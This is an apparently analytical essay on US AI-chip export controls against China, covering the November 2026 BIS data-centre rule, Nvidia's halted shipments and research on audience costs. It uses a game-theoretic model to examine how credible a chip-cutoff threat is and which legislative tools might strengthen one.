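Whatever its motive, Beijing's refusal reduces both sides' losses from a cutoff. In the earlier threat game, with *b* at 3 and *c* at 8, suppose China would lose 100 from a cutoff and 30 from a concession. If Beijing lets in only a fifth of the chips and everything at stake in the cutoff shrinks in proportion, *b* falls to 0.6, *c* to 1.6 and China's loss from a cutoff to 20. Washington then needs an audience cost of 1, rather than 5, to carry out the threat. But China won't concede even if it is certain that the cutoff will follow, because it would lose 30 from the concession and only 20 from the cutoff.

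### The rule on data centres abroad

Beijing's import limits didn't apply to the American chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

BIS took 18 months to issue the replacement. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which the non-enforcement policy had left unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and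 Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS told data-centre operators acting in good faith that they didn't have to stop their existing operations.

BIS announced the new controls on 16 November 2026 and brought them into force on 19 November. It issued them as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Morrison Foerster describes three main changes for data centres:

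- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for customers with no link to China. Sales to American-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt, though the exporter has to report them.
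- Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions".

Computing power counts as significant above a total processing performance of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $23 million, a small sum for a company training a leading AI model. BIS adds together the computing power of sites linked to work as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a large cluster across several buildings. A data centre that bought chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later switches enough of them to Chinese customers.

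Under the rule, Chinese companies can still use computing power abroad for the systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites, because the Commerce Department doesn't consider these systems an equal threat to national security. They can also rent chips in data centres inside the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026).

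### What Beijing could learn from the rule

The rule is strong evidence that Washington will impose a large loss on chip sellers. Jefferies estimated that it put tens of billions of dollars in revenue at risk, far more than the licensed H200 sales. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would have a much bigger effect on China than blacklisting a single company.

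But the exemption for American cloud companies should reduce that loss. Nvidia was also in an unusually weak position to object, days after Huang's resignation. Koren said the scandal had put Huang's argument for selling to China "into question", but it could regain support once the scandal fades.

A greater difficulty with using the rule as evidence about threats is that its purpose is denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, and it named nothing Beijing could do to have the rule lifted. The officials who wrote the rule evidently thought the benefit of the cutoff, *b*, was greater than its cost, *c*. That is a reason to expect further controls even if China makes concessions.

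In the first example of a chip threat, *p* was 0.5, *q* was 0.1 and complying was worth 40 to China, more than the 30 it would lose by making the concession. If the rule raised *p* to 0.7 and *q* to 0.45, complying would be worth only 25, which is less than China would lose. The rule would then have made Washington's next threat less likely to work, even though it would have made Washington look tougher.

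China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, made a similar complaint, saying the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". Bloomberg reported that the truce rested on an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology controls and China kept exporting critical minerals. If Chinese officials thought they had kept their side, they had just seen Washington impose a cutoff anyway. American officials, meanwhile, complained that shipments of rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Each government could therefore believe that the other had broken the bargain first, a common problem with unwritten terms.

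Washington could still attach a demand later. It announced the rule just as Trump was leaving for talks with Xi, and he had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings. BIS could grant data centres their licences if China sent more magnets. But if Washington had planned to trade the rule away, it would normally have told Beijing what it wanted, and there is no public sign that it did.

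The exemption for data centres in the United States may give Washington new leverage. A Chinese company that buys a chip can keep using it after a cutoff, but one that rents a chip in Texas loses access as soon as the operator closes its account. The renter can't stockpile computing power either. If the rule drives Chinese companies to American data centres, Washington could later threaten to cut off their access, which could do more immediate harm than stopping sales. Beijing could foresee this risk and might not let its companies depend on those data centres.

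Chinese officials also had to judge how much of the US government supported the rule. BIS had publicly attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Asked about the dispute between the Treasury and the Commerce Department, Trump said, "They both are acceptable but they are different views". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing saw these divisions as a cause of the new controls, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

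If Garcia Herrero is right, Beijing may have learned more about which officials were winning in November than about American resolve. The rule also depends on BIS to process the licences. The Information reported that the head of BIS, Kessler, had been pressing staff to approve H200 exports faster. The number of licences BIS grants by February will be better evidence of Washington's determination than the text of the rule.

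Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were considering a proposal to let Congress review licences for advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Such laws would strengthen efforts to deny China access to the chips, but they would also limit a president's freedom to restore supply in return for a concession.

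### Nvidia stops its licensed shipments

On 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, Kress told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". AsiaOne reported that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left these products out of its sales forecast.

Nvidia may have stopped selling the chips to China because Beijing was turning most of them away. Its board may also have wanted to avoid a trade that was attracting investigators. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's newly appointed chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He might have been referring to either the US or the Chinese government.

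The halt is poor evidence of Washington's resolve, because nobody has shown that the government asked for it. It does show a weakness in any American assurance, which is that a licence permits a company to sell chips but doesn't oblige it to. If Chinese officials agreed to a demand in return for continued supply, they would also have to trust Nvidia to keep selling. The *q* defined earlier therefore includes the chance that the seller stops for its own reasons. Washington could reduce that risk by making Nvidia a party to the bargain, for example through a contract to deliver a fixed number of chips.

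The halt also leaves Washington with less to threaten for now, because revoking the H200 licences would have little effect while Nvidia isn't using them.

### Beijing's response up to early December

The day after the announcement, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the dispute wasn't resolved. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could retaliate simply by letting the suspension expire.

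Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, breaking with almost five decades of practice, and the Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI. But the talks did not resolve the disputes over chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

China then extended the suspension. Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the chip rule and was keeping its options for retaliation open, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Xi also wanted stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

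Beijing was the sender here, and it had been careful not to say what the "necessary measures" would be or when it would take them, so it could wait without obviously backing down. American officials could take the extension as a sign that retaliation will do less damage than Lutnick feared when he warned of a trade war. But Chinese companies had lost only part of their access by then, because existing data centres had until February to get licences.

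The wider trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before that deadline. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to extend the truce before it knows how much computing power it will lose under the rule. If it extends the truce and BIS then refuses most of the licences, Chinese officials will have one more reason to doubt that a concession protects their supply.

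## Whether leaders are punished for backing down

A president who publicly sets a deadline for a chip cutoff can't wait as easily as Beijing could after its vague promise of "necessary measures". In the earlier example, with *b* at 3 and *c* at 8, the president carries out the cutoff only if the audience cost *a* is more than 5. Researchers disagree about whether real leaders lose that much by backing down.

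### Survey experiments

The best-known evidence that voters punish empty threats comes from an experiment in Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked 1,127 American adults to read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president says the US military will push the invaders out but never sends troops. The invasion succeeds in both versions. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among people who read about the empty threat. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reports that the reasons people gave for disapproving were mostly the president's inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence.

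But only one of the two presidents threatened war, so they differ in more than consistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people may punish a leader both for being inconsistent and for threatening force at all, and they call the second punishment a belligerence cost. Suppose 60% of people approve of a president who stays out, 52% approve of one who makes a threat and stands by it, and 44% approve of one who makes a threat and drops it. A comparison like Tomz's would show an audience cost of 16 points, but 8 of those points would be a belligerence cost. Kertzer and Brutger separated the two in an experiment and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

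A president incurs the belligerence cost by making the threat and can't recover it by following through, so it is a sunk cost. Only the inconsistency cost ties the president's hands. In the invented example, *a* would therefore be 8 points of approval, not 16. A threat to stop chip sales would alarm fewer people than a threat of war, so its belligerence cost is probably small, except among people who work for chipmakers or own their shares.

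*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that the scenarios in earlier experiments mix up audience costs with perceived incompetence. A president who makes a threat and gets nothing for it looks incompetent, even to people who don't care about consistency. If voters dislike the incompetence, a president with a good excuse should lose less support. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz in which audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can point to new information that made backing down sensible. Trump's officials offered this kind of excuse for the H20 reversal when they said Huawei now had a similar chip.

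Voters also seem to punish broken threats more than broken promises. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that if people value consistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. They found that presidents lost support both for backing down from a threat and for breaking this promise, but less for breaking the promise. If the same is true of chips, a president would lose less support for cutting off chips after promising to supply them than for failing to carry out a threatened cutoff. A public statement would therefore do less to convince Chinese officials of a promise than of a threat.

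In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found that Republicans imposed the same audience costs on Trump as Democrats did. They ran the study during the 2016 presidential transition, before he had made and dropped any threats as president, so it may not describe how voters would react ten years later.

In all these experiments, researchers tell people directly that the president made a threat and didn't carry it out. Snyder and Borghard point out that real news coverage may make the failure much less obvious. Suppose only 5% of Americans notice that a president has backed down over chips, and approval of the president falls by 16 points among them. Overall approval then falls by 0.8 points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

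### What historians found in real crises

Snyder and Borghard studied crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian governments, and found hardly any sign that audience costs had influenced the outcome. They looked for a public that had opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat, because only a desire for the leader to be consistent could explain that, and found no clear case. Leaders suffered for backing down mainly when the public had been hawkish before the threat.

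Snyder and Borghard's explanation is partly that leaders avoid clear commitments. A leader who warns of "grave consequences" can later argue that the warning didn't cover what the other side did, or that it meant a milder response. Voters also care more about whether a policy is wise than about whether it matches an earlier speech, and they care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. Authoritarian governments, moreover, may not understand how a leader can be punished at home for backing down. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to character more than to political pressure.

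Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which covers about a dozen great-power crises between 1875 and 1962. He argued that democratic leaders prefer not to make commitments they can't easily back out of, and that their opponents pay little attention to such commitments.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replies that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If public commitments restrict leaders, it is odd that opponents ignore them, and if they don't, leaders have no reason to avoid them. Slantchev also finds support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911, during a dispute with France over Morocco, the German foreign secretary Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling at home. The German government later accepted terms that its public saw as humiliating, and suffered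 heavy political damage.

The two claims could both be true if opponents make mistakes. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* reproduce a passage in which Trachtenberg writes that the more sophisticated Soviet officials understood how domestic politics limited what an American president could do over Cuba in 1962. The information had been available all along, but the Soviet side had ignored it. If the target of a chip threat made the same mistake, the president would have to carry out an expensive cutoff that a better-informed target would have avoided by conceding.

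The German case also shows that leaders outside full democracies can face audience costs, so Washington can't assume that Beijing is free to back down. According to Slantchev, Fearon suggested it was plausible to assume that democracies face higher audience costs, but his model never showed this, and many later researchers treated the assumption as a finding.

Critics and defenders disagree most about how to interpret the lack of archival evidence. Gartzke and Lupu argue in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that leaders who planned to tie their own hands with a public speech would be unlikely to write the plan down, because a public that learned of it might not punish them for backing down. Leaders may also sense that their words affect their reputation without ever saying so. And if leaders who fear punishment avoid empty threats, historians will see few punishments even when the fear is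 strong. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that researchers can then check whether they were punished. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they consider the clearest test, the leaders backed down and their public didn't punish them.

I think the critics are right that audience costs are smaller and harder to create than Fearon supposed. But a target has little reason to care whether voters would punish the president for inconsistency or for being soft on China, since either would be a reason to carry out the cutoff. The distinction matters more to the president, because voters who would be angry about any concession to China will be angry with or without a deadline, so announcing one adds little to *a*.

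### Approval for imposing sanctions

Presidents may also gain support by imposing sanctions. *Playing to the Home Crowd?* (Whang 2011) compared US presidents' monthly approval ratings from 1948 to 1999 with the dates on which they imposed sanctions. Because unpopular presidents may impose sanctions to raise their approval, Whang estimated the effect of sanctions on approval together with the effect of approval on sanctions. In a model where presidents react to past ratings, imposing a sanction raised approval by 1.2 percentage points in the following month, while involvement in a more serious crisis raised it by about 4 points. In a model where presidents anticipate future ratings, imposing a sanction raised approval by 3.3 points.

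These gains don't depend on whether the sanction works, which may explain why governments impose so many that fail. They also don't depend on the president having made a threat, so in the threat game the extra approval is part of *b*, the benefit of the cutoff itself, not part of *a*. If the extra approval raises *b* from 3 to 4, the president needs an audience cost of only 4 to carry out the threat. But the president also has more reason to cut off the chips after the target has complied, so *q* may rise along with *p*.

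Whang assumes that sanctions cost the sender almost nothing, which is reasonable for most of the cases he studies but not for a chip cutoff. He mentions that when losses fall on particular businesses, those businesses can organise against a sanction more effectively than the public can support it. His results also cover only the start of a sanction, so they don't show whether a president who lifted it soon afterwards would lose the approval gained by imposing it.

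### Why audience costs can both discourage and encourage threats

Leaders who expect to be punished for backing down will think harder about whether to make a threat. In *Estimating Signaling Games in International Relations* (2021), Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco fitted a signalling model to data on economic sanctions and found that leaders threatened sanctions most often when their audience costs were low or high, and least often when they were in between. Earlier methods had missed this pattern. The paper showed that the usual methods often give wrong estimates because a signalling game can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

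The threat game shows how the U shape arises. Suppose the sender values a concession at 6 and would lose a net 5 from a cutoff (*c* is 8 and *b* is 3). One target in five gives in to any threat, perhaps because it would lose very little by conceding. Four in five give in if they are sure the sender will carry out the threat. Everyone can see how large *a* is.

| Audience cost (*a*) | What the sender does if the target refuses | Chance that the target concedes | Sender's average gain from threatening |
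|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Backs down and loses nothing | 20% | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 |
| 3 | Backs down and loses 3 | 20% | 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2 |
| 6 | Carries out the cutoff and loses 5 | 80% | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.8 |

With no audience cost, the sender may as well make a threat. With an audience cost of 3, bluffing hurts the sender, but it would still back down, so targets don't believe the threat and the sender does better not to make one. Once the audience cost, *a*, is greater than 5, the sender would follow through, so targets concede much more often and threats become worthwhile again.

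Because of the U shape, a president's audience costs can't be judged just by counting threats. Voters might severely punish a president who threatens other countries every week for backing down, or they might not punish that president at all. To tell which, Chinese officials would have to look at what happened after targets refused. A president who often backs down and keeps making threats probably has low audience costs.

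Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco had earlier applied a similar approach to military disputes in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018). They found that higher audience costs made a government more likely to start a dispute in 81% of directed dyads, which are pairs of countries with one treated as the potential challenger. They also found that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries influence audience costs. The United States has a free press and a growing rivalry with China, which should raise *a*. But the US Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, which should lower it. Snyder and Borghard note that a leader about to leave office may not care about punishment.

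### Who notices a reversal over chips

Most voters probably don't know the difference between an H20 chip and an H200. Gartzke and Lupu stress that audience costs arise only if the public knows enough to notice a leader backing down, and that people generally know little about foreign policy. The audience for a chip threat is therefore mainly people who follow the subject professionally.

Investors welcomed the H20 reversal. Nvidia's shares rose by about 4% on 15 July 2025, the day after the company announced that sales would resume. Trump has often treated the stock market as a measure of his success. If a president gains support from investors by dropping a threat, that gain should be subtracted from the audience cost, *a*. For example, if backing down brought a penalty of 4 from voters and Congress and a benefit of 3 from investors, the effective audience cost would be 1.

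In late July 2025, twenty security specialists wrote to Lutnick asking him to restore the restriction. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Anthropic also continued to oppose sales of powerful chips to China. These critics can influence officials and supply arguments to Congress, but they have few votes of their own.

Members of Congress had the most power to punish Trump. Democrats attacked both the H20 and H200 decisions, but this did him little harm because they already opposed him. Republican criticism could have hurt him more, but it was usually directed at other people. Moolenaar sent his objections about the H20 to Lutnick, and in 2026 he and Mast questioned Nvidia's executives. Members of both parties backed bills to limit exports, but the bills challenged the policy more than the president.

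Trump's approval ratings show no obvious punishment either. Gallup put his approval at 37% in July 2025, when he reversed the H20 restriction, and 40% in August. It was 36% in November and again in December, when he approved H200 sales. These figures can't rule out a small effect, because a monthly poll has a margin of error of several points and voters were also reacting to many other things. But a loss of support too small to appear in the polls probably didn't worry the White House.

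Five months after the H20 reversal, Trump allowed sales of a much more powerful chip. This also suggests that the reversal didn't lose him much support, since he would otherwise have had good reason not to go further.

Neither decision is a clean test of audience costs, however. Trump had made no public demand of Beijing over the H20, and he inherited the ban on H200s from Biden. Most of his critics wanted China to have fewer chips regardless of what he had said, and some had called for limits on the H20 while he was still allowing its sale. They were objecting to the policy, as Snyder and Borghard would predict, and would probably have objected almost as much if he had never restricted the H20. The two decisions do show that Trump could anger these critics without serious political damage. If he made an explicit threat over chips and then backed down, they could also complain that he had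 broken his word.

### The threat over digital taxes

Trump made such a threat on 25 August 2025, though not against China. On Truth Social, his social network, he put all countries with digital taxes or regulations "on notice". Unless they removed measures he considered discriminatory, he said he would impose large additional tariffs on their exports and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". Digital services taxes, which are charged on the revenue large online companies earn in a country, fall mostly on American firms such as Google and Meta.

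This was the kind of conditional threat that US chip policy towards China had lacked, but Trump left himself plenty of room to back down. He didn't name any countries, set a deadline or specify which chips he would withhold. He also combined the chip threat with a tariff threat, so he could claim to have acted without restricting chip exports.

The main targets refused. The European Commission replied the next day that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its market. Less than two weeks later, it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. Britain, France, Italy and Spain still had their digital services taxes at the end of the year. Canada had dropped its tax in June, after Trump broke off trade talks, so the August threat can't have led to that concession.

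Malaysia is a possible exception. In a trade agreement with the United States that October, it promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminated against American companies. Malaysia's data-centre industry depends on American chips, so the country had more reason than most to fear a cutoff. But it was also negotiating over tariffs, which are enough to explain the promise.

Trump did not carry out the chip part of the threat against the Europeans who refused. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative instead threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. The major chip rules of January and November 2026 were about China's access to computing power, and BIS did not link them to digital taxes.

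Trump was not visibly punished for backing down. The people who follow chip policy most closely did not want Britain or France to lose their chips. Security specialists want allies to use American technology, and chipmakers want to sell it to them. Both groups would have been angrier if he had carried out the threat. *Trade Rage*, a study of audience costs in trade disputes, notes that politicians often make public threats about tariffs but only sometimes carry them out. One more abandoned threat was therefore unlikely to attract much attention.

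The threat game may explain why the Europeans could refuse without much risk of a cutoff. Withholding chips from an ally has almost no security benefit, so *b* is close to zero. If *c* is 8, a cutoff would make sense only if the president would lose more than 8 by backing down.

The refusals also give a rough idea of how little the targets believed the threat. Suppose a cutoff of AI chips would have hurt a country twenty times as much as dropping its digital tax, and that the country trusted Washington to keep supplying chips if it complied. It should then have complied if it thought the chance of a cutoff was above 5%. The real threshold was probably higher, because governments also dislike giving up control of their taxes and may fear that conceding will invite further demands. If those concerns made conceding five times as harmful, the threshold would be 25%. Governments that still refused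 presumably thought a cutoff was less likely than that, or expected to have time to give in before one began.

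## Ways to make a cutoff threat more believable

Trump lost little by dropping his threat over digital taxes, so a public statement alone is unlikely to convince Beijing that a president would cut off its chips. A sender has other ways to make *a* + *b* greater than *c*. It can raise *a* by making backing down more damaging to itself, raise *b* by making a cutoff more useful in itself, or lower *c* by protecting its own companies and public. It can also take part of the decision away from the president.

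### Laws with automatic triggers

Congress could make the threat more believable by requiring a cutoff whenever a specified event occurred, unless the president signed a waiver. At present, chips that BIS has already licensed can ship unless it acts to stop them. Suppose *a* is 3, *b* is 3 and *c* is 8, so the president would normally back down. If the political damage in Congress from signing a waiver would raise *a* to 6, he lets the cutoff go ahead.

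The United States tried writing a threat into law to deter nuclear tests. A 1994 law required the president to impose sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. India carried out tests in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. The threat was credible, but it stopped neither India nor Pakistan, which tested its own devices later that month. Congress then loosened the requirement within months. In July, after complaints from American farmers who were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, it exempted agricultural credits. In October, it let Clinton waive many of the other sanctions for a year.

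A trigger also depends on who decides whether the event has happened. From 1985, US law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this while Pakistan was helping the United States against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the troops had left. An AI training run might be easier to hide than a nuclear test, so a president who wanted to avoid a chip cutoff could more easily say that the evidence was unclear.

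### The bills before Congress in December 2026

In early December 2026, Congress was close to limiting the president's discretion over chips, though not by making a cutoff depend on China's behaviour. Congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the bills needed to be included. Congress had not yet published the final text.

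The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which senators had shortened from two years, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Banks, the Republican leading the effort in the Senate, presents the ban as support for Trump's existing policy (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The ban would mainly stop the president from reversing that policy.

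A House bill would give Congress 30 days to review each licence for less advanced chips such as the H200 before BIS could issue it. Brian Mast proposed it in December 2025, as the administration was moving to approve H200 sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares the review to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

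The comparison suggests that the review would rarely stop a determined president. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains Mast's version, Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them. A chip review would mainly give Congress notice of what the president was about to approve. Since few people notice a reversal over chips, that could raise *a* a little.

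Six senators introduced a stricter version in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It would have ended every existing licence for advanced AI chips for China on the day it became law. BIS would have had to refuse each new application within one business day, until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the cutoff would have depended on how quickly officials wrote it.

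BIS would also have had to certify that each sale would not harm the US lead over China in total installed computing power. Every chip sold to China adds to China's total, so a strict official could have refused to certify almost any sale. None of these conditions offered China a licence in return for a concession.

For the newest chips, a ban like this is denial, and it prevents the president from offering Blackwell chips as a reward. It could still strengthen a threat to cut off H200s by making the cutoff last longer. In the earlier example, China would lose 100 from a year without chips and 30 from conceding, so a three-month cutoff was too short to make it concede. If certifications and congressional review extended the cutoff to five months, China would lose about 42. It would then do better to concede, provided it was sure the cutoff would otherwise happen and trusted Washington to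 keep supplying chips after it conceded.

Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a much tighter limit in August 2025. According to congress.wiki, his House bill would allow a shipment of advanced chips to China only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. If Congress did nothing, China would get none of these chips. No president could credibly promise to supply them, because both chambers would have to approve every shipment.

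The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, deals with smuggling. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips, so that officials can tell whether somebody has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department could choose among several methods, including location checks over the internet and periodic inspections.

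Tracking would make a threat more effective by raising *L*, the target's loss. In the earlier example, intermediaries supplied 60% of the blocked chips, which cut China's loss from 100 to 40. If tracking reduced that share to 20%, China would lose 80. Rehman, who has no legal background, warns that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a data centre that knew about a visit in advance could move the evidence. Nvidia has already started some tracking itself. On 30 November, it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use software that can track its processors for US government audits, Faisal reported.

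### Licences that expire

BIS normally issues export licences for four years. If it issued them for three months instead, the president could carry out a threat by letting them lapse. To back down, he would have to renew them while Congress and the press were watching, which would raise *a*. Chinese companies would also find it harder to stockpile, because each licence would cover only one quarter's supply.

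A threat not to renew chip licences becomes less believable if renewal is routine, because the target has evidence that the next deadline will also pass without consequences. China's most-favoured-nation trade status worked much like a one-year licence, and Washington renewed it every year for two decades, even in 1994, when Clinton had threatened not to.

Short licences could also raise *c*. Some Nvidia products take more than a year to make, so the company would have to order parts for chips it might not have permission to sell. If a chip were designed only for China, Nvidia could suffer another write-down like the one on the H20. Short licences would work better for chips such as the H200, which other customers want.

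Frequent renewals create more opportunities for supply to fail after the target has complied. If each quarterly renewal has a 95% chance of going through, the chance that all four go through in a year is about 81%. The sender could reduce this risk by renewing automatically unless somebody formally finds that the target has broken the agreement.

### Lowering the cost in advance

A sender can find other buyers for the chips before it makes a threat. Suppose China would pay 100 for a chip that Nvidia could otherwise sell for only 60 on the open market. If an American cloud company had agreed to buy any blocked chips at 80, Nvidia's loss would fall from 40 to 20 per chip. The cloud company would want a fee for taking that risk. If the US government paid the fee, it would be a reducible cost in Quek's sense, because the United States would recover some or all of it by carrying out the cutoff.

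This arrangement could fail if the cloud company had no electricity for the extra chips when they arrived. Mast's bill might help by giving buyers more places to put the chips. It would let "trusted" American companies send chips to most countries without a licence, as long as the companies kept control of them and installed no more than half of their computing power abroad.

The government could instead compensate chipmakers for their losses. This would lower *c* for the president, because chipmakers lobby hard over large losses, while each taxpayer would barely notice a small one. The total cost to the country would stay the same, since taxpayers would cover what shareholders would have lost. At the October 2026 quarter's rate of sales, the 25% tariff on H200s could raise about $2.4 billion a year, a little over half of Nvidia's H20 write-down. Money already in a fund would be more convincing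 than a promise that Congress would pay later.

However, a chipmaker that expects the government to compensate it for its losses has less reason to limit its sales to China, so a cutoff would require larger payments. The government could cap the payments, but then a company with losses above the cap would start lobbying again.

A stockpile of rare earth magnets limits the damage from a retaliatory Chinese embargo and can make one less likely. In the earlier example, the risk of a rare-earth embargo added $20 billion to the expected cost of a cutoff. If a stockpile halved the damage, that expected loss would fall to $10 billion. China would then have less to gain from an embargo, and if that halved the chance of an embargo, the expected loss would fall to $5 billion.

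A stockpile of rare earth magnets eventually runs out, and Chinese officials can estimate when. The sender may also have stored the wrong magnets, since cars and missiles use different ones. China licenses magnet exports and could refuse to sell enough to build a reserve. New factories solve these problems better but take longer. In July 2025, the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, an American rare earth company, a minimum price for ten years. It also agreed to ensure buyers for the magnets from a new plant, which the company planned to open in 2028. China could still retaliate in other ways, for instance through its antitrust case against Nvidia.

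### Agreements with other supplier countries

If other suppliers join a cutoff, the target has fewer places to buy substitutes, so *L* is higher. The sender's companies also lose fewer customers to foreign rivals, which lowers *c*. A president who backed down would let down the allies that had agreed to take part, which raises *a*.

Lisa Martin's *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993) examines how governments get others to join their sanctions. It finds more cooperation when the leading sender accepted significant costs itself and when an international institution called for the sanctions. Martin argues that this is because other governments worry about bearing the losses alone if the leader changes its mind. A leader that accepts costs, or makes its commitment through an institution it values, gives them some reason to expect it to continue.

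Martin's finding conflicts with the advice to lower *c*. If the United States had lined up other buyers and compensated Nvidia, the Netherlands might ask why Dutch companies should give up sales when American ones were losing nothing. Washington could point to what it had already spent on preparations, or offer Dutch companies the same protection, which would make the preparations more expensive.

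The MATCH Act, the third bill in the defence package, relies less on persuasion. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. ASML expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China, according to Faisal, so the Dutch government has a substantial sender cost. Negotiators had already softened the bill so that ASML could seek US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. An ally that joins only under pressure may enforce the controls weakly or drop them when the pressure ends.

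More partners also mean more governments that can refuse to act. If a cutoff needs three governments and each has an independent 80% chance of taking part, the chance that all three do is about 51%. This risk is smaller for Washington with finished AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule already covers chips made in Taiwan.

### Chip supply in an international AI agreement

Some proposals for governing AI would use access to chips as both a reward and a penalty. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates AI to an agreed standard. Governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised AI hardware to them. National governments would have to stop these shipments themselves.

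Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and use their control of the chip supply chain to prevent other countries from developing AI that broke the club's safety standards. O'Keefe outlines these commitments but gives no procedure for deciding whether one has been breached. Neither proposal estimates what a cutoff would cost the supplying countries, so a potential violator can't use either one to judge whether those countries would be willing to bear that cost.

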